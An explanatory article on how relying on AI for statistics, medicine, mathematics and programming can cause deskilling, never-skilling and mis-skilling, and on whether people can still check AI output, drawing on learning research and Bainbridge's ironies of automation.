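# Deskilling when students and professionals use AI for technical work they have not learned to do

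## What does it mean to lose a skill to AI, or never to learn it?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. Writers first applied the word to factory and office work, and now apply it to people who use AI to write code, solve mathematics, analyse data or read medical images. Some of these people used to do the work themselves, and others never learned it. Both groups may be unable to notice when the AI is wrong. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

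Suppose a biology student who never learned statistics grows six tomato plants, three with a new fertiliser and three without, and measures ten leaves on each. She gives the sixty measurements to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps by itself. The agent produces a chart and some working code, and concludes that the fertiliser makes leaves larger and that a difference this big would rarely arise by chance. She must now decide whether to trust that conclusion. It may be right, but suppose the agent treated the sixty leaves as independent measurements. Leaves on the same plant resemble each other because they share roots and a pot, and the student fertilised whole plants. Her experiment therefore compares three plants with three plants, which is seldom enough for such confidence. Someone who had taken one good statistics course would probably ask about this, but the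 student has no reason to, and the code runs without an error.

Her position is ordinary at the end of 2026. AI models write and debug software, analyse data and solve research-level mathematics, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The person who set the task may see only the finished product.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, learning it wrong

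If every analysis in her degree goes this way, the student will graduate without the statistics that earlier students learned by struggling through their own data. This is never-skilling, failing to acquire a skill at all because a tool did the work through which the person would have learned it. Suppose instead that she reads the agent's code, takes it as a model, and next year repeats its error of counting every leaf when she analyses a new experiment by hand. This is mis-skilling, learning a tool's errors or bad habits as if they were correct practice. Her supervisor analysed his own data for fifteen years and would once have caught the problem immediately. It is deskilling if he has since given all such work to an agent and now misses the problem because he is out of practice.

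Most of the published examples come from medicine. When a patient arrives with chest pain, the doctor has to draw up a broad list of possible causes, called the differential diagnosis. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites a study of about 42.6 million US emergency visits for chest pain, in which doctors diagnosed acute coronary syndrome (the group of conditions that includes heart attacks) in only 5.1%. More than half of the patients had causes outside the heart. A trainee who always gets the first list from an AI practises comparing lists but not making one. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, explains the possible damage using illness scripts, which are doctors' mental outlines of how a disease usually presents. If AI repeatedly does the reasoning, a script may never form (never-skilling), may fade from disuse (deskilling), or may form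 with mistakes in it (mis-skilling).

Deskilling and never-skilling call for different remedies. Some weeks of doing his own analyses might restore the supervisor's skill, and he probably still remembers that measurements can fail to be independent, even if he has grown slow at spotting it. The student never had the skill, so someone has to teach her from the start. Simar Bajaj and Joseph Sakran argue in an opinion piece, summarised in AInauten's *What happens when medical students rely on AI*, that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason can recover, but one who never learned may not. If checking an analysis takes some of the skill of doing one, as many writers argue, the difference also affects who is fit to check the AI's work.

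Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, treats being a novice as relative to a particular domain and time. A professional programmer who picks up an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) is a novice at that library. So when experienced engineers use AI to work with new tools and afterwards know little about them, they have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one. This is more exact than sorting people by career stage, with never-skilling for trainees and deskilling for veterans, as a 2026 Perspective in *Nature Medicine* roughly does, according to *AI In Dental Education*.

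Some apparent disagreements in the field are less puzzling given which skills the participants already had. A news article in JMIR contrasts two studies. In one, endoscopists found slightly fewer adenomas (growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous) after a period of AI-assisted procedures. In the other, radiology residents who had examined X-rays with AI made fewer errors. Laurah Turner, an associate dean who works on AI in education, tells JMIR that the two studies are not really comparable because their populations, designs and specialties differ. The endoscopists already had the relevant skill, while the residents were still learning theirs.

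None of these terms refers to a general decline in intelligence. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think there is good reason to worry about people acquiring and keeping skills, but are less sure that handing work to AI will erode basic cognitive abilities. They point to research on cognitive training, in which people improve at the task they practise but hardly at all at others. Abilities that training barely improves may also be hard to erode. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a perspective article from October 2026, lists deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling alongside two possible outcomes that need not be losses: AI may free a doctor's attention for harder judgements, or may shift the core of the job from recall towards checking.

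### Where the word comes from

Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith and worked as a pipefitter, made the argument behind the word "deskilling" in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He held that employers cut the cost of labour by splitting complex work into simple steps that lower-paid workers can do, while knowledge of the whole process passes to management. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* quotes his phrase for one principle of this system, the "separation of conception from execution", which means that managers plan the work and workers carry it out.

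The dictionary entry *de-skilling* says the term summarizes the central ideas of Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, but adds that national workforce statistics tend not to support his conclusion about where occupations were heading. Some skilled trades disappeared, others came to demand more skill, and new ones, such as computer programming, grew quickly. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), Braverman himself thought it was too simple to say that capitalism steadily makes all work simpler.

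Braverman wrote about work, and above all about jobs. A shipyard can deskill pipefitting by replacing its pipefitters, even though the men it dismisses still know how to fit pipe. The present worry is about what a person still knows how to do. Adam Smith came closer to it in 1776, in a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* reprinted in the introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book. Smith wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to exert his understanding and "naturally loses, therefore, the habit of such exertion". Medical writing still uses both senses of deskilling. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins with a fall in the skill that a task requires and moves in the next sentence to the erosion of a clinician's independent reasoning.

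Medical writers separated never-skilling from deskilling because the older term left out trainees. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 papers on deskilling and found that nine defined it, all as a reduction of existing skills. Because medical students have few such skills to lose, Natali and colleagues added the term "upskilling inhibition" for AI taking away chances to acquire new skills, which is close to never-skilling. Also in August 2025, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) listed deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling side by side in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, citing an earlier source for the terms.

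El Tarhouny and Farghaly consider never learning a skill, or never-skilling, a greater concern than losing one. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a medical framework for preventing it. The framework's developers concede that there is no direct evidence from medical training, and they base their case on learning theory and early signs from outside the clinic.

### Assisted and unaided performance

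Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without AI. Researchers usually treat unaided performance as the measure of skill. The biology student's assisted performance in statistics may be excellent even though her unaided performance is close to nil.

Teachers and employers used to infer ability from finished work. Cheating aside, the inference was sound, because people needed the skill to produce a competent analysis. With AI, they can now produce one without it. Fan uses Y for the immediate output and K for what the person can do alone, measured before (K₀) and after (K₁) a period of AI use. Learning is K₁ − K₀, which can be zero or negative even when Y rises.

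Fan cites a case from an online learning platform with records of 3.2 million interactions. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so the cause is uncertain, but anyone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that the students were improving. MIT News describes a similar result outside technical work, from a Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged news headlines paired with images. They were more accurate with a chatbot's help but got worse at spotting misinformation on their own.

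Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool or another person, and much of it is harmless. A student who lets software compute an average has more attention left for what the average means. Abdulnour and colleagues accept offloading rote tasks for this reason, but see danger in offloading complex ones, such as clinical reasoning. They also link such offloading to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Greengrass adds a further step, metacognitive offloading, in which the person also stops judging whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the output fits the case. The biology student offloads the arithmetic, which is fine, but without realizing it she also offloads the question of whether sixty leaves count as sixty independent measurements.

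People can use the same AI tool in different ways. Delegating use means asking the AI for the finished answer, code or text and using it as is. Explanatory use means asking for explanations or hints, or questioning the output until the user understands it. If the student had asked the agent why it chose its test and what would make that test wrong, she might have learned about the leaves.

The Next Web reports on a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which software engineers learned a new library and later took a quiz. The high scorers had asked conceptual questions or requested explanations alongside the code, while the low scorers had delegated the whole task or relied on the assistant to fix their bugs. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have preferred explanations. Delegation is also common among students. Fan cites an Anthropic analysis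 of 574,740 student conversations that classed about 47% as "Direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with minimal engagement. The classification doesn't measure what students knew before or after the conversation.

### How studies measure skill

Researchers measure AI's effect on skill by randomly assigning who gets to use it, so that the groups start out alike on average. Simply comparing students who use AI heavily with those who avoid it would mix the tool's effect with prior ability, because weaker or keener students may turn to AI more often. In the experiments, both groups practise or do a task, then take a test without AI. Some researchers test within the same session, which measures what people hold in mind at that moment. Others wait; one trial that Fan reviews gave a surprise test 45 days later. A demanding test also includes problems unlike those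 in the practice.

Never-skilling is hard to measure because the student's score doesn't fall. A student who knew no statistics in September and still knows none in June gets the same score both times. The failure shows only when she is compared with a similar student who did the work without AI and learned. A trial with novices therefore needs a comparison group above all. To study deskilling, researchers also need a measurement from before people started using AI, which hospitals and firms often never took. To detect mis-skilling, they need to examine the mistakes themselves, because a low score could mean either that someone knows nothing or that they have learned the AI's error.

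Random assignment also shows less than it appears to, because researchers can assign a tool but people choose how to use it. One student may click through a tutor's hints without reading them, while another may take a finished answer and test every line. Fan notes that in the studies under review, researchers sometimes randomised the kind of assistance but never how much of the thinking people did themselves. The idea that outcomes depend on who does the thinking fits the results well but remains unproven.

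Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert their results to a common scale, the effect size. The usual one is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / typical spread of scores

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from its group's average. If one group averages 70 points and the other 60, and the spread is 20, then d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group outscores about 58% of the other group when d is 0.2, and about 79% when d is 0.8.

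Three results in Fan's review show the range of effects. The engineers who learned a new library with AI did worse on the quiz than those who learned it without AI (d = 0.74), so the average engineer without AI outscored about 77% of those who had it. Across a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. In contrast, a trial with 211 participants found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Readers should compare signs carefully, because some papers write a loss as a negative number and others report only its size.

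A large d also doesn't guarantee a large practical loss. Because d is the gap between groups divided by the spread of scores, the same ten-point gap yields a bigger d among people of similar ability than among people of mixed ability. Nor can a d from one afternoon's quiz be used to estimate the effect over a career. Many of the studies are also small. In a review of 56 studies that Fan cites, only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum requirements for statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, and when they do report one, they often overestimate it.

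## Does checking an answer take the skill of producing it?

A short argument connects the loss of skill to the safety of AI-assisted work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply it to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and compress it into the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". In full, it goes like this:

1. AI output is sometimes wrong.
2. People must catch the errors that matter.
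3. Catching them takes competence in the subject.
4. People gain and keep that competence by doing work of the same kind.
5. People who use AI do less of that work.
6. So using AI weakens people's ability to check AI.

Researchers can measure how often AI is wrong, though the answer changes with each new model. They can also test whether people learn a subject mainly by doing its work, and whether AI users do less of that work. A student who asks only for hints may do nearly as much as before. The premise that people must catch the errors is partly a decision about which risks to accept, and it assumes that no machine will catch them instead. The premise that catching errors takes competence is partly a matter of definition, since nobody can judge an answer wrong without some idea of what would make it right. How much more a checker needs to know has to be tested, and it varies enormously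 from task to task.

The conclusion follows only if the skill needed to catch errors is the same one people gain by doing the work. If checking takes less knowledge, and people can get that knowledge from a short course or from talking to specialists, they can stop doing the work and still be able to check it.

### Cheap checks

Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can check a completed grid by looking at its rows, columns and boxes, even if they couldn't have solved the puzzle. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI for tasks without an exact test of success, gives the usual explanation that producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while judging one doesn't. Mathematicians sometimes exploit this difference. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes certificates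 that let anyone else confirm the result quickly. Some optimisation problems also yield certificates, which let a phone check a powerful computer's result.

Suppose an AI reports that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying the vector by the matrix should then make it three times as long without changing its direction. Instead it gives (2 − 1, 1 − 2), which is (1, −1) again, so the eigenvalue is 1 and the AI is wrong. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on AI in university mathematics, calls such checks bounded. Osano writes at one point that a student who couldn't have found the eigenvectors can't run this check, but elsewhere grants that students can confirm results they couldn't have produced. The second view is right, because the student has to know what an eigenvector is and how to multiply a vector by a matrix,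 but not how to find eigenvectors.

Even an easy check can miss errors it doesn't test for. Suppose an AI solves x³ − 7x + 6 = 0 and reports the roots 1 and 2. Both work when the student puts them back into the equation, since 1 − 7 + 6 = 0 and 8 − 14 + 6 = 0. But −3 is also a root, and checking 1 and 2 doesn't reveal it. Someone who knows that a cubic can have three roots will at least wonder whether one is missing.

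Programmers can check code by writing tests, which run it on inputs for which they already know the right output. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, points out that checking code by reading it is tedious, while a good set of tests gives the answer quickly. Without tests, following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. The essay also gives examples where checking an answer takes far longer than producing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

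*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an online post, argues that checking seems easier than producing because of a biased choice of examples. People who think it is easier often have in mind a class of problems called NP, which are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The post's counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anybody can write one, but no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Commenters replied that this hardly matters in practice, because a customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a clearer one. That only works if the customer notices that he can't tell. The biology student with the tomato plants doesn't ask for a clearer analysis, because the one the student has reads fluently and raises no doubt.

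### Errors that no test catches

A clinic asks an AI agent for a program that removes duplicate patient records. The agent decides that two records are duplicates if the surname and date of birth match, and writes tests for that rule. The code passes every test, then merges the records of twins because the rule itself is wrong. A receptionist who can't program might catch a mistake that an excellent programmer who has never worked with patient records might miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which test individual pieces of a program.

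Other programming errors do take a builder's knowledge to find. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that auditing an experimental pipeline for subtle bugs takes the same expertise as building it. One of its examples is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the data used to train a model and makes the model look more accurate than it is. The checker has to work out what the program ought to compute, trace what each step does, and decide whether each difference is harmless. People who write the code themselves do most of this reasoning as they write, but a checker has to do it afterwards, often under deadline pressure that makes it tempting to skim.

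In statistics, the problem is often an unstated assumption. The student with the tomatoes can recompute both averages and rerun the code, and she will get the same answer, because the arithmetic is right. Her mistake is treating leaves from the same plant as independent. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of measurements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of leaves per plant and ρ is the correlation between leaves on the same plant. With ten leaves per plant and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so her sixty leaves provide about as much information as eleven independent ones. The correction takes a minute, but she has to know that leaves from the same plant may be correlated.

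The choice of model can be wrong even when everything after it is right. Osano takes the question of how many fish people can catch in a lake each year without wiping them out. In a simple model, the stock P changes at the rate

rP(1 − P/K) − H

where r is the natural growth rate, K is the largest stock the lake can support and H is the yearly catch. The stock replaces itself fastest when the lake is half full, at a rate of rK/4, so an AI may well give rK/4 as the sustainable catch. If r is 0.4 and K is 10,000, that is 1,000 fish a year. The algebra is correct, but the answer leaves no margin. If r is really 0.36, the lake can replace at most 900 fish a year, and a catch of 1,000 will eventually destroy the stock. No substitution exposes the problem, because the checker has to question the model and the estimates that went into it. Osano holds that only a student who has worked through the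 mathematics will see this. That is doubtful, since a fisheries officer who has watched a stock collapse might distrust the figure without solving anything.

In a proof, an invalid step can look just like a valid one. An example is "the gaps between successive terms shrink to zero, so the sequence approaches a limit". This is invalid because the sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, ... have gaps that shrink to zero but still grow without bound. A student who has never met such a counterexample has little reason to question the step. Osano cites research by Selden and Selden, who found that undergraduates can be poor at judging whether a purported proof proves its theorem, and may rely on its format and symbols instead of its logic. A proof assistant, software that checks every step mechanically, would reject the step, but someone would still have to confirm that it checked the intended theorem.

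*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If this is right, AI will tend to be less reliable on tasks that take an expert to check than on tasks that people can check easily.

### Knowing when to check

Osano describes a "verification instability" that could arise if universities settle on having AI produce the mathematics and people verify it. Verifying open-ended work takes much of the competence needed to do it, and students may have built that competence by doing the work they now hand to AI. The arrangement would then weaken the ability it depends on.

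Osano considers it a worse problem that people judge their own understanding badly, and that the least competent judge it worst. An analyst who is out of practice may still feel uneasy about a result and call a colleague. A student who never learned the subject may feel no unease and so not look for a check. Even an easy check, such as putting the root back into the equation, requires somebody to think of it.

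Osano's evidence is that people's confidence in having understood technical material correlates only weakly with how well they understood it. This supports the claim that people judge their own understanding badly, but not the claim that the least competent judge it worst. Even if the least competent did overestimate themselves most, part of that pattern would be arithmetic, since someone who scores close to zero can hardly underestimate themselves. The argument does not need this stronger claim, because if confidence is a poor guide to understanding, people who check only when they feel unsure will skip many checks they need.

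Osano grants that nobody has proved students must do mathematics by hand before they can verify it, and that AI might help them reach the same understanding another way. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues less cautiously that junior attorneys learn how contracts work by drafting them and making mistakes, and that if AI does the drafting, they eventually lose the mental framework for evaluating its drafts at all. This is a plausible account of how lawyers have learned so far, but it doesn't show that drafting is the only way to learn, and people in several occupations seem to have found another way.

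### Critics, editors and managers

Most film critics couldn't direct a film, and many editors couldn't write the books they improve. In science, according to Physics World, managers and peer reviewers have to make decisions in areas where they have no training. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans explain this by "interactional expertise", their term for fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they hold that someone can gain it through conversation alone and can then make technical judgements as well as a practitioner.

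Their best example is Collins himself, who spent years among the physicists of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with its director, Barry Barish, about whether the planned four-kilometre detectors would work. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached low enough noise, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which gets more light into the detector. It hadn't, and the full-sized detectors would need it. Collins had found an unstated assumption in work that he could not have done himself. Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though he considered this a hard engineering problem and not a fundamental obstacle.

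So a checker doesn't always need the skill of producing an answer, but Collins's substitute for that skill was hard to acquire. He later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a question-and-answer test, but only after nearly a decade of immersion, and the test excluded mathematical questions. In his argument with Barish, he drew on the criticisms of a disaffected LIGO scientist. When he tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

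Collins and Evans also suggest, as an idea that still needs testing, that interactional expertise declines without regular contact with people who do the work. A manager who works with engineers can pick up their way of thinking, but if the engineers hand their work to AI, he will have fewer people to learn it from. He could discuss the subject with an AI instead, but Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of a science can make people feel they understand it when they don't.

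Some familiar examples of people checking work they can't produce are also weaker than they look. Peer reviewers have usually written papers like the ones they review. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, leave it unresolved whether reviewers and literary critics only talk about a field or also contribute to it. Managers often judge the source instead of the work. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares a novice choosing between experts to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. A manager can likewise look up how often an AI tool has been wrong, but he can't learn from that whether it is wrong this time.

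Clients and editors often judge whether they like something rather than whether it is correct. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) separate preference-setting, or deciding what one wants, from verification competence, and think that only the latter is clearly at risk from handing work to AI. A shopkeeper who can't program can tell whether her new website does what she wanted, but not whether it keeps her customers' card details safe.

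The examples of critics and managers show that some people can check work they could not produce. But they also suggest that catching a bad model or a hidden assumption takes long familiarity with the subject, which someone who has only received finished answers from an AI won't have.

### How many errors get through

One commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are free to miss things. If a missed error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Another answered that nobody would dare to write papers on those terms either, and that people can delegate work as long as errors have a meaningful chance of being caught. What matters on this view is how many errors get through, and that depends on the AI as well as on the checker:

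Undetected errors = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Outputs (N) | Error rate (e) | Errors made | Detection rate (d) | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10% | 9 |
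| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 10% | 45 |

With the less reliable AI, undetected errors rise from 8 to 28 when the checker loses skill. But with the better AI, even a nearly useless checker lets through only 9, about as many as the skilled checker did with the worse one. A more reliable AI can therefore offset a weaker checker. If the error rate fell from 4% to 0.8%, it would offset having no checker, since only 8 outputs would be wrong. Skill would still help, because a good checker with the better AI leaves 2 errors instead of 9.

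The last row of the table shows how volume can cancel the gain. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that better AI lets one person produce many more plausible results with little extra effort, while somebody still has to verify them one at a time. The detection rate may also fall without any loss of skill if developers remove the obvious mistakes first, since the remaining ones will be harder to spot. Nobody can measure d from ordinary work, because the errors that checkers miss go uncounted. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes planting known errors among verified cases and counting how many the checkers find.

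Some philosophers go further and say people should stop using their own judgement where a source is reliably better than they are, since mixing it in can only make the result worse on average. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems, in which people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse than the AI alone. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that people should usually defer to an AI with an established advantage, but says they should hold back if the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself, if it shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they know something that it probably didn't consider. A novice can notice that two authorities disagree, but recognising the other exceptions will often take some knowledge of the subject.

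The formula leaves out severity. A misspelt label and a tenfold overdose each count as one error, so 8 missed errors can do more harm than 28 less serious ones.

It also leaves out false alarms, so a checker who rejects everything scores a perfect d. In a worked example by Gan and Gan, checkers who wrongly flag 5% of sound work catch 50% of errors, and the same checkers catch 78.9% if they wrongly flag 20%. For 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 4%, moving to the higher flagging rate reduces missed errors from 20 to about 8 but raises false alarms from 48 to 192. Someone has to investigate each false alarm, and a checker who lacks confidence in the subject may introduce errors by changing work that was sound.

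Finally, the formula gives the same result for 40 unrelated errors as for one error repeated 40 times. If 40 biologists analyse their own experiments, they will make different mistakes, and their results may conflict, prompting someone to check them again. If all 40 use the same AI model and it counts leaves as independent measurements, they will all be overconfident for the same reason, and comparing their results won't reveal the error. Asking a second AI may not help because, as Gan and Gan point out, a human reviewer and a second model may both be relying on the same incorrect reference.

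## How do practice and disuse change a skill?

Suppose the biology student had analysed her tomato plants herself. She picks a statistical test, enters all sixty leaves and gets an impressive result. Her supervisor asks how many plants she fertilised. She says only three, and then works out what she did wrong. A year later she is measuring fish in tanks with nobody to ask the question, so she has to remember to ask it herself.

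A learner attempts a task, fails, diagnoses her error and later recalls the lesson. AI can interrupt this process at any step. If an agent does the whole analysis, she makes no attempt and has no error of her own to diagnose. If she writes the code but pastes every error message into a chatbot and copies the fix, she attempts and fails but never diagnoses. If she learned the method last year but lets AI choose the test this year, she misses only the recall. In the first two cases she may never acquire the skill (never-skilling), and in the third she may lose a skill she had (deskilling).

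### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on the difference between performance, which is what people can do during practice or just after it, and learning, which is the lasting change that lets them do it weeks later or in a new setting. Help during practice can raise performance and reduce learning, so a student with a ready answer can look as if she is learning well when she is not.

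In a 1968 experiment from their review, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some alone and some with another person physically guiding them. The guided group did better during training, but six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

Memory experiments show a similar reversal. In one from 1978, people who studied material repeatedly recalled 50% of it five minutes later, while people who tested themselves instead recalled 28%. After two days, the repeated studiers recalled 23% and the self-testers 25%. The self-testers' lead was tiny, but they had forgotten very little, while the others' recall had fallen by more than half.

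Robert Bjork calls obstacles that lower scores during practice but improve later memory "desirable difficulties". The experiments closest to technical work come from school mathematics. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) point out in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* that in most textbooks, nearly all the problems after a lesson use the method it taught, so students know what to do before they read the question. In a 2014 classroom experiment by Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess, students practised some kinds of problem in blocks and other kinds mixed together, then took an unannounced test. They scored 72% on the kinds they had mixed and 38% on the kinds they had blocked, according to The Learning Scientists' *Interleaving* (2021). Course material from Queen's University (2018) gives the effect size as 1.05, which is very large for a change only in the order of the exercises.

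Mixing seems to work because it forces students to choose a method. *The Effect of Interleaving Practice* (Taylor and Rohrer, 2010), an earlier experiment with children, found that mixing lowered scores during practice but doubled them a day later. The children's errors suggested that they had got better at matching each problem to the right procedure. Somebody who asks an AI agent to analyse her data gets no practice at choosing a method.

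Attempting an answer can help people learn even when the attempt fails. Soderstrom and Bjork describe experiments in which people studied pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". Some people guessed the second word before seeing it. They almost always guessed wrong, but they remembered the pairs better than people who had only read them. This suggests that a student may gain something by trying a problem before asking AI about it, though learning word pairs is very different from learning statistics. The guessers also saw the right answer immediately afterwards. A student who can't start a problem and never sees the solution probably learns little from trying.

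Learners are poor judges of which study methods work. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students thought that cramming study into one session worked better than spreading it out, although hundreds of experiments have found the opposite. In another, 84% listed rereading among their study strategies and only 11% mentioned practising recall. Students who choose for themselves will therefore often choose the method that feels easier, and AI makes practice feel very easy. AI may also make them less willing to struggle, since in some experiments people who had used it gave up sooner on later problems they faced without it.

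### How unused skills fade

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill loss in 1998, pooling 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports their findings. People retested within a day had lost almost nothing, about 0.01 standard deviations, but after a year or more without practice the loss was 1.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that loss puts the average person below about 92% of the group's scores at the end of training.

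Performance fell more on mental tasks, such as problem-solving and decision-making, than on physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical tasks. Accuracy also fell more than speed (1.02 against 0.33), though Tatel doubts that the two are directly comparable because people can trade one for the other. If that pattern holds for people who review AI output, a reviewer who is out of practice might work almost as fast as before but miss more errors.

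The figure for a year or more is also uncertain, because only 2% of the results, perhaps four, came from gaps longer than a year. About half came from gaps of a week or less. A later meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse.

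Better data now exist for skills that involve physical movement. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who stop practising lose half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. These estimates are somewhat useful for surgeons and pilots, but the meta-analysis left out purely mental skills, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a programmer forgets how to debug.

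People relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes early studies in which psychologists used themselves as subjects. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained himself over 11 days. Another psychologist relearned typing after a gap of 25 years and again 25 years later, when he was over 80. Relearning took less time than learning in these studies, but they involved only one or two people and simple tasks.

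Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's "new theory of disuse" distinguishes a memory's storage strength, which is roughly how well a person has learned something, from its retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now (Bjork, 2009). Disuse lowers retrieval strength, so a person can fail a test on a skill that is still largely there. On this account, the biology student's supervisor has a stored skill to revive, but the student does not.

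More initial practice may also slow the forgetting. In a 1929 experiment, people who kept studying word lists after they could recall every word remembered more of the words up to 28 days later. In one meta-analysis, the benefit of this extra practice was 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed didn't report enough to tell how much extra practice people had done.

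### Bainbridge's argument

Quick relearning doesn't help someone who needs the skill immediately. This problem is central to *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) discusses chemical plants and aircraft. She argues that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails.

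An operator who takes over an automated plant needs manual skill to steady it and mental skill to find the fault, and both fade without use. After years of watching, he may overcorrect and make the plant oscillate, and then he can't easily tell whether the fault or his own clumsiness is the cause. He usually takes over because something is wrong, so he needs more skill than an ordinary operator, but lack of practice has left him with less.

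Restricting the operator to watching doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep looking out for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch for these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The company also expects the operator to judge the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator.

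She also saw that the trouble might take a generation to appear, because former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, using skills that their successors would have no chance to learn. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by scattered studies, and it applies most strongly where people have to act fast. She says that if shutting a plant down is simple and cheap, the machinery should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight can't shut itself down. A biologist can usually wait a week and ask a statistician about a suspicious result, but only if she notices that something may be wrong. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later in three fields that depend on technology,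 and concluded that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots are an obvious group for testing Bainbridge's claims. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make.

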